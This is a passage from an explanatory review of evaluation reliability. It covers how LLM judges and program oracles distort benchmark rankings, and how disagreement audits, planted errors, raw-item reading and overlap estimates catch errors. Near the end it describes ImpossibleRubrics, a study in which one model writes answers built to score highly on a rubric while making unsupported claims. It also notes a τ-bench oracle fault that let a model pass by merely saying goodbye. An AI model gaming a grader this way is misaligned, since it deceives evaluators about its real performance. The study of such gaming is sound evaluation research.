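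Both judges put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction multiplied the false gap by 2.6 with Mistral Large and by 1.9 with Gemma 4 31B. Separate error rates removed the false certainty but made the intervals too wide to be useful. Only PPI++ put the right model ahead, and it overstated the gap by about ten points.

The cause was a large difference in how the judges graded the two models. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma 3's. The published error rates show a larger difference in sensitivity than in specificity, although Fiedler draws attention to the low specificity for Gemma 3. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's right answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. Some of its rejections of right answers may have been reasonable, because the judges graded the reasoning, and faulty reasoning can lead to the right letter.

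Self-preference did not cause this reversal. Gemma 4 31B belongs to the same family as Gemma 3, but it also rejected far more of Gemma 3's right answers than of Qwen's.

Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and checking whether the difference could be zero. This check would have clearly flagged a problem on the biology questions but not on the mathematics questions, where the difference in J was compatible with zero. The two models' true accuracies in mathematics differed by only 0.3 points, yet the uncorrected scores put Gemma 3 behind by 4.6 points with one judge and 3.8 with the other. The shared correction increased these gaps to 8.9 and 5.7. The intervals for all four gaps excluded zero. PPI++ gave gaps of less than one point, with intervals that included the true gap.

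Errors can also cancel by luck. On the law questions, Mistral Large greatly overrated both models, but by nearly the same amount, so the uncorrected gap between them was 2.5 points and the true gap was 2.6.

### How much rankings change in practice

Studies that simulate random mistakes tend to find stable rankings. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a safety benchmark covering several countries, randomly changed the judge's labels 1,000 times at rates based on the judge's observed disagreement with people. The average rank correlation with the original ranking was between 0.93 and 0.98, where 1 means the same order. The formula predicts this stability, because random mistakes at equal rates shrink the gaps between models without favouring any of them. *XL-SafetyBench* acknowledges that the test does not rule out systematic bias.

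Correcting the judge's real mistakes is a better test, but such tests are usually small. *KnowVis* (2026), a benchmark for image generators, had people correct the judge's mistakes on 50 images from five models. The leading model stayed first, and no model moved by more than one place. That is too few images to show that the judge's errors are negligible across the benchmark.

Replacing the judge can change a ranking far more. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five recent models judge 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons between nine systems. The two best judges each ordered two of the 36 pairs of systems differently from the human votes. Two others each differed on six pairs, and GPT-6 Luna differed on 15, close to the 18 expected from a random ranking.

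Human votes clearly favoured one system in 23 of the pairs that Han and Kim compared directly. Even with up to 100 verdicts per pair, GPT-6 Luna as judge did not reliably reach the human conclusion for 16 of those 23. The judges in this study chose the better response rather than marking answers as correct, so disagreeing with the voters isn't necessarily a mistake. But the result shows that a ranking can depend heavily on the judge, whereas Remeli and Hardt found that correcting for judge bias changed rankings only slightly.

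*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found a similar dependence on the judge. In 15 pairs of models, one model was expected to beat the other. One judge confirmed the expected order in 12 pairs, but every judge confirmed it in only eight. The paper also found that between two and seven of the nine gaps between neighbouring places on a leaderboard were too small to be reliable because the benchmark had too few prompts. Even a perfect judge would not have made those gaps reliable.

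High agreement with people gives limited protection against such false differences. In Arawjo's simulations of correct-or-incorrect marking, a strongly biased judge with a kappa of 0.81 still produced a false difference between equally good groups about 37% of the time. Arawjo found the same problem in 860 real student essays on four topics. Trained raters had found no significant difference in quality between the topics (p = 0.47). The averaged scores of six language models agreed substantially with the raters' scores (weighted kappa of 0.66), but they differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002). After a PPI-based correction using 30 human-marked essays per topic, the false difference was no longer significant.

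## Which checks find errors that a random sample misses?

When a judge makes few mistakes, people checking a random sample spend most of their time confirming correct grades. Targeted checks find more errors per hour. People can focus on answers where a mistake is likely, plant a known number of mistakes, or have a program check part of the answer. Each method works only for certain kinds of error, so the benchmark's overall error rate still has to be estimated from a random sample.

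### Marking the answers on which two judges disagree

If a second judge grades the same answers as the first, experts can concentrate on the answers where the two verdicts differ. If one of those answers has a correct verdict, at least one judge must have graded it wrongly.

Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, did this for Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 competition math problems. To make a revised benchmark, Omni-MATH-2, they edited 647 problems and set aside 247 that a judge can't mark against a short reference answer, such as problems that ask for a proof or need a missing picture. Five models answered the remaining 4,181 problems. Two judges then marked every answer against the reference: Omni-Judge, a small model made for the original benchmark, and GPT-5 mini.

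| Model | Score with Omni-Judge | Score with GPT-5 mini | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% | +1.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% | +6.5 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% | +5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% | +4.4 |

Kimi leads when Omni-Judge grades the answers, and Gemini leads when GPT-5 mini does. With either judge, the 95% intervals for Kimi and Gemini don't overlap, so either ranking would have looked certain on its own. The judges differed most on the hardest quarter of the problems, where Omni-Judge scored Gemini 12.0 points lower and Kimi 3.9 points higher than GPT-5 mini did.

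The judges disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, and two PhD-level mathematicians marked 100 of these. Fourteen cases were due to errors in the dataset, of which 11 were wrong or incomplete reference answers and three were unclear problems. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the rest, which matches 81 of 84 cases if two of the remaining 86 were left undecided. It usually failed to recognize that two expressions were equal. For example, it rejected GPT-5's answer of (3 + √93)/6 when the reference was 1/2 + √93/6.

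The 96.4% applies only to the disagreements, which make up 8.1% of GPT-5's answers. If the 100 cases were typical, Omni-Judge misjudged about 290 of the 4,181 answers, or 7%, not counting any errors that GPT-5 mini shared. A random sample of 100 answers would have contained about seven of these errors, while the 100 disagreements contained 86.

Comparing the two scores would not have revealed the problem. GPT-5's score changed by only one point because Omni-Judge's wrong rejections and false acceptances largely cancelled out. The scores imply that GPT-5 mini accepted about 190 answers that Omni-Judge rejected, and rejected about 150 that Omni-Judge accepted.

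The experts did not check the disagreements over Gemini's answers, although these determine which model ranks first. Omni-Judge was probably wrong in those cases too, but the evidence for the new ranking is indirect. In difficult cases, the experts also consulted several language models, including GPT-5, which had written the answers they were checking.

### How the same judge passed its first test

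*Omni-MATH* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024) introduced both the benchmark and Omni-Judge. The main judge was GPT-4o, which was also one of the 15 models tested. Omni-Judge was the cheap alternative, trained on about 17,600 of GPT-4o's verdicts.

Graduate and doctoral students marked 100 answers for the validation. GPT-4o agreed with the students on 98% of the answers, and Omni-Judge agreed with them on 86%. Gao and colleagues then compared Omni-Judge with GPT-4o, instead of with people, on answers from eight models.

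| | Validation in 2024 | Audit in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people marked | 100 | 100 disagreements on GPT-5's answers |
| Omni-Judge's mistakes among them | 14 | 86, of which 5 involved dataset faults |
| Its error rate on all answers | About 14% | At least about 7%, for GPT-5's answers |
| Agreement with the other judge | 91.3%, with GPT-4o | 91.9%, with GPT-5 mini on GPT-5's answers |
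| Did both judges rank the models the same way? | Yes, all eight | No, the top three changed order |
| Scores of the models compared | 19% to 61%, with GPT-4o | 79% to 90%, with GPT-5 mini |

The two judges agreed almost equally often in both years, but their rankings matched only in 2024. There is no sign that Omni-Judge became less accurate. The tested models had improved and their scores were closer together, so errors that made little difference in 2024 could now change the ranking.

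Omni-Judge's 91.3% agreement with GPT-4o is also weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because Omni-Judge learned from GPT-4o's verdicts. The figure mainly measures how well it imitated GPT-4o, including GPT-4o's mistakes. Its 86% agreement with human marks is a clearer sign of its limits. Gao and colleagues recommended Omni-Judge as a cheap tool for "quickly evaluating and iterating models", and 86% agreement may be enough for that, but it isn't enough to separate models three points apart.

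### Errors that both judges share

Experts who mark only the answers on which two judges disagree never see those that both judges got wrong, and judges' errors are often correlated. Some of the problems that Ballon and colleagues had set aside illustrate this. The original competition versions of 61 problems contained a picture. On 28 of these, GPT-5 replied that it lacked the information to solve the problem, and a manual inspection confirmed that the information was missing. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies incorrect and Omni-Judge marked 27 incorrect, so an expert who looked only at disagreements would have seen just one of the 28.

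Faulty reference answers can stay hidden in the same way, because both judges compare answers with the same reference. One problem asked for all pairs of positive whole numbers (m, n) for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference listed four pairs, but there are infinitely many, and GPT-5 described them all. GPT-5 mini followed its instructions and rejected the answer. Omni-Judge accepted it after wrongly concluding that it matched the reference. If Omni-Judge had compared them correctly, both judges would have rejected the correct answer and nobody would have reviewed it.

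To limit such errors, people also need to check a random sample of the answers on which the judges agree. GPT-5 had 3,843 of these answers. If a check of 100 found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would still be 3.0%, or about 113 mistakes.

A second judge with a different origin should share fewer errors with the first. GPT-5 mini comes from the same family as GPT-5, so it may accept mistakes typical of GPT-5. Experts see those mistakes only if Omni-Judge rejects them. AMIGO's second model had a similar weakness, and nobody marked the disagreements in AMIGO.

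### Planting known errors

Another method is to give the judge answers that are known to be wrong and count how many it rejects, because a random sample contains too few wrong answers. If a judge rejects all of 60 planted wrong answers, the upper bound on its false acceptance rate is 4.9% for errors of that kind.

In *Physics as the label for measuring and correcting materials reasoning*, Kurban, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) found that the restriction to errors of that kind matters. They used a set of oracles for materials science, which are ordinary programs that compare a model's statements with physical facts. For example, X-rays reflect from a crystal only at certain angles, so a program can test whether the angle a model reads from a measurement is possible for that material.

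Kurban and colleagues planted violations in 10%, 30% and 50% of the cases in real reference data, and all six types of oracle caught every violation. The test also exposed a bug in one program, which checked whether a material's magnetisation was exactly zero and so raised false alarms for 82 of 3,000 materials with values very close to zero.

People then reviewed at least 100 real cases of each type in which an oracle had reported a violation by one of two models. They confirmed between 77.2% and 95.3% of the reports, depending on the type. The X-ray oracle had the lowest rate, with 23 of 101 reports unconfirmed. In 16 of those 23, the model's angle was within 1.0° of a correct one, but the program accepted only angles within 0.5°. Testing with planted errors had not revealed that the program was too strict about near misses.

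False alarms like these make the models look worse than they are. The X-ray oracle found no violation in 51.7% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's cases. If only 77.2% of the reported violations are real and the oracle misses none, the true figure is about 63%. Kurban and colleagues call the assumption that the oracles miss none an idealisation. People reviewed only the cases that the oracles had flagged, so nobody knows how many natural violations the oracles missed.

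For a judge that marks answers, planted errors should therefore resemble the ones that models make. People can collect answers they have already confirmed to be wrong, or change a detail in a correct answer. They should also include correct answers in unusual forms, to check whether the judge wrongly rejects them. For example, a program could have rewritten Omni-MATH's reference answers with a common denominator, which would probably have exposed Omni-Judge's main weakness before anyone used it.

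### Planting faults in the oracle

People can also plant faults in an oracle to test whether their checks would catch them. Chen (2026) did this in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* with τ-bench, a benchmark in which a model serves a simulated customer by changing entries in a shop's or an airline's database. The oracle is a program that compares the final database with the one the correct actions would have produced and searches the model's replies for required words.

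Chen wrote eight checks. Five test whether the oracle behaves consistently, for instance whether it leaves the database unchanged and whether its verdict depends on the order in which it scores the conversations. The other three use known answers:

- A conversation in which the model changes nothing must fail, even if the model says the required words.
- The reference solution must pass.
- An accepted alternative spelling of a required word must pass.

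Chen then prepared 21 faulty versions of the oracle, covering seven kinds of fault, and tried each in three settings. In 57 of these 63 trials, a separate test could distinguish the faulty oracle from the sound one. The eight checks detected the fault in 54 of the 57 and reported no faults in the sound oracle.

The three misses all came from one fault, in which the oracle suppressed its own error messages. The check for crashes needed such a message to start, so it recorded "not applicable" instead of a failure. A summary by kind of fault would hide this, because the checks caught at least one version of each of the seven kinds. Chen also notes that the result of 54 out of 57 doesn't establish how well the checks catch unknown faults, because Chen devised all the planted ones.

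A real fault had already distorted Chen's data. To compute the correct result, the oracle reset the database, ran the reference solution and left the database in that state. The benchmark's own software was unaffected because it used the first verdict. Chen's software scored each conversation again after it ended, when the database already contained the reference solution's result, so a model could pass by only saying goodbye.

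When Chen replayed the recorded actions on a clean database, the success rate over 4,320 conversations fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped from 98.0% to 64.4% and fell from first place to third. Qwen3.7-Plus moved up to first, although its rate also dropped, from 97.7% to 73.1%. The original 0.3-point gap between these two models was too small to be meaningful, but the corrected gap of 8.8 points is statistically significant.

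This error affected 29% of the conversations, so carefully reading ten random ones would have exposed it about 97% of the time. People often spot-check language-model judges, but they may not think to check a program whose verdicts define success.

Known-answer tests take a few minutes to run on a language-model judge. The judge should reject an empty answer and an answer to a different question, and accept an exact copy of the reference answer. A judge can pass all of these tests and still accept subtle mistakes.

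### Reading the raw items before computing statistics

People who compare marks in a spot check may not notice that the question is incomplete or that the marks come from broken data. Ballı's project, described in the first section, shows how convincing a result from broken data can become. One judge, GLM, chose the faithful answer in 64% of the Turkish pairs and 96% of the English ones. Before discovering that the false answers had been cut short, Ballı ran several tests that researchers use to check that an effect is real.

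A larger sample confirmed that one judge, GLM, did far worse in Turkish than in English. Ballı found a plausible cause in GLM's technical reports, which suggested that it was trained on little text in languages such as Turkish. In a controlled experiment, GLM then chose correctly in 61% of cases when DeepSeek wrote the false answers and in 100% when Gemini wrote them. Ballı took this as proof that GLM had particular trouble with DeepSeek's texts.

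The experiment had in fact compared broken items with sound ones, because the output limit applied to DeepSeek's texts but not to Gemini's. Ballı read DeepSeek's Turkish answers and found none usable. Of these answers, 81.0% were only the start of a polite phrase such as "Of course", 12.2% repeated the correct answer word for word, and the rest were other fragments. After the correction, GLM scored 100% on DeepSeek's items too.

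All the earlier tests had assumed the items were valid. A larger sample only contained more broken items. Using several judges would have made the fault even harder to detect, because the majority vote of three judges was right on 96.2% of the faulty data.

The fault also distorted a second result that was partly real. Ballı measured how often judges preferred an answer with a bullet point in front of it. DeepSeek chose the bulleted version 43% of the time when the Turkish answers had one or two words, and 81% of the time when they had 16 or more. With the shortened answers, it appeared to prefer plain text.

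Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 raw items for each condition (each combination of model, language and prompt) before calculating anything. The spot-check formula gives the number of items needed for a 99% chance of seeing at least one faulty item, which is seven if half are faulty, 13 if 30% are, 21 if 20% are and 44 if 10% are. Ballı also suggests reporting the average length of the generated texts and the share that are fragments or copies, both of which a program can calculate for the whole set.

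Reading items from each condition separately can catch faults that a random sample misses. If a fault affects every item in one of ten equally large conditions, 20 items drawn at random from the whole set will include two affected items on average, but none about 12% of the time. Reading so few items also can't be relied on to catch rare faults.

When a benchmark uses a judge, the same reading can cover the question, the answer, the reference, the judge's full output and the mark the program extracted from it. A reader can easily spot the missing pictures in Omni-MATH this way, although neither judge flagged them. Ballon and colleagues also urge researchers to look at their data, because systematic checks had missed most of the faults they found.

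### Using a program for the parts it can check

Even a benchmark that needs a judge usually contains some answers that a program can mark. In a random sample of 200 Omni-MATH problems, the answer to 74% was a number, a single formula or a simple list of values. Gao and colleagues therefore also used a program to mark one model's answers to all 4,428 problems, and compared the results with GPT-4o's verdicts.

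| | GPT-4o accepts | GPT-4o rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Program accepts | 2,053 | 66 |
| Program rejects | 545 | 1,764 |

Used alone, the program would have given the model a score of 48%, compared with 59% from GPT-4o. The program accepted fewer answers mainly because it can't recognise every equivalent way of writing a result, so its rejections are weak evidence that an answer is wrong.

The program is much more reliable when it accepts an answer, so the 66 answers that only GPT-4o rejected were a good place to look for GPT-4o's mistakes. But 30 of these disagreements came from a fault in the program, which had failed to read both the answer and the reference and had treated two empty strings as a match. Gao and colleagues regard most of the other 36 as errors by GPT-4o, though some are debatable.

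They kept 2,821 problems that a program can mark, and report that the program and GPT-4o rank seven models in the same order. This check is not fully independent, because they had already removed every problem on which the program and GPT-4o disagreed about the first model's answer. That was bound to raise agreement on the remaining problems.

A program can be even more useful if it tests an answer against the question instead of the reference. In the problem about mn − 1, trying all pairs of numbers up to ten is enough to find (9, 2), since 17 divides 85, which shows that the reference answer was incomplete. In another disagreement, the mathematicians had to prove that a sum in the reference was always equal to ⌈n(n + 1)/3⌉, the formula in GPT-5's answer. Calculating both for the first hundred values of n would have quickly shown that Omni-Judge's rejection was suspicious, though it wouldn't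 have proved that they are always equal.

In longer texts, a program can check whether a quotation appears in its source or whether the figures add up. An answer that passes these checks still needs a judge, because the program can't assess whether the argument around them is sound.

### Estimating the errors that nobody found

If two people look for the judge's errors in the same answers, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how many errors they both missed. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population similarly: they mark some animals, release them and check how many animals in the next catch are marked.

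Suppose the first checker finds 12 errors and the second finds 10, with 6 in common. The second checker found 6 of the first one's 12, which suggests that the second notices about half of all errors. The 10 errors would then be half of the total:

estimated total = (12 × 10) / 6 = 20.

Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors, so about four remain unseen. The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. A standard formula gives a 95% interval for the total number of errors from 16, the number already found, to about 25.

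The calculation assumes that an error found by one checker is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. In practice, some errors are obvious and others are subtle. Suppose there are 30 errors, and each checker notices 70% of the 15 obvious ones and 10% of the 15 subtle ones. Each finds 12 on average, and about 7.5 of these are found by both. The estimate is then 12 × 12 / 7.5, or about 19 instead of 30. Together the checkers have found 16 or 17 errors, so they expect two or three more, but 13 or 14 remain.

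Errors that neither checker can recognise don't affect the estimate. If both believe the same false fact, the estimated total stays at 20 however many answers contain it. False alarms make the estimate too high, because two checkers will rarely mistake the same correct answer for an error, so their overlap looks small. Someone has to confirm each reported error before the total is estimated.

Two or more language models can replace the human checkers, but they often rely on the same source. For example, the benchmark in *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) consists of questions that the supplied evidence can't answer, such as a request for the exact probability that a drug prevents an illness when no trial has tested this. One model writes a marking rubric, and another writes an answer designed to get a high score from it. An oracle, also a language model, then decides whether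 the answer makes unsupported claims, using a certificate, which is a prepared list of what an honest answer may and may not say.

Qin and colleagues ran three versions of the oracle on the same 45 answers, with the same rubrics and scores. With the first version, 15 answers (33.3%) counted as successful deception, compared with 34 (75.6%) with the second and 30 (66.7%) with the third. The second and third versions both flagged all 15 answers that the first had flagged.

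The overlap formula is misleading here. For the first and third versions, it gives an estimated total of 15 × 30 / 15 = 30 deceptive answers, which would mean the third version found them all. But the second version flagged at least four answers that the third did not. Either the third version missed some deceptive answers or the second raised false alarms, and the overlap isn't enough to tell which.

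Even the 15 answers that all three versions flagged are not certain, because the versions used the same certificates. Qin and colleagues warn against treating this agreement as independent proof. They had already found one certificate, about vitamin D, that was too lenient. It allowed the answer that vitamin D does not reduce mortality, although the evidence was too weak to settle the question. Until they corrected the certificate, any number of oracles could have followed it and agreed on the wrong verdict.
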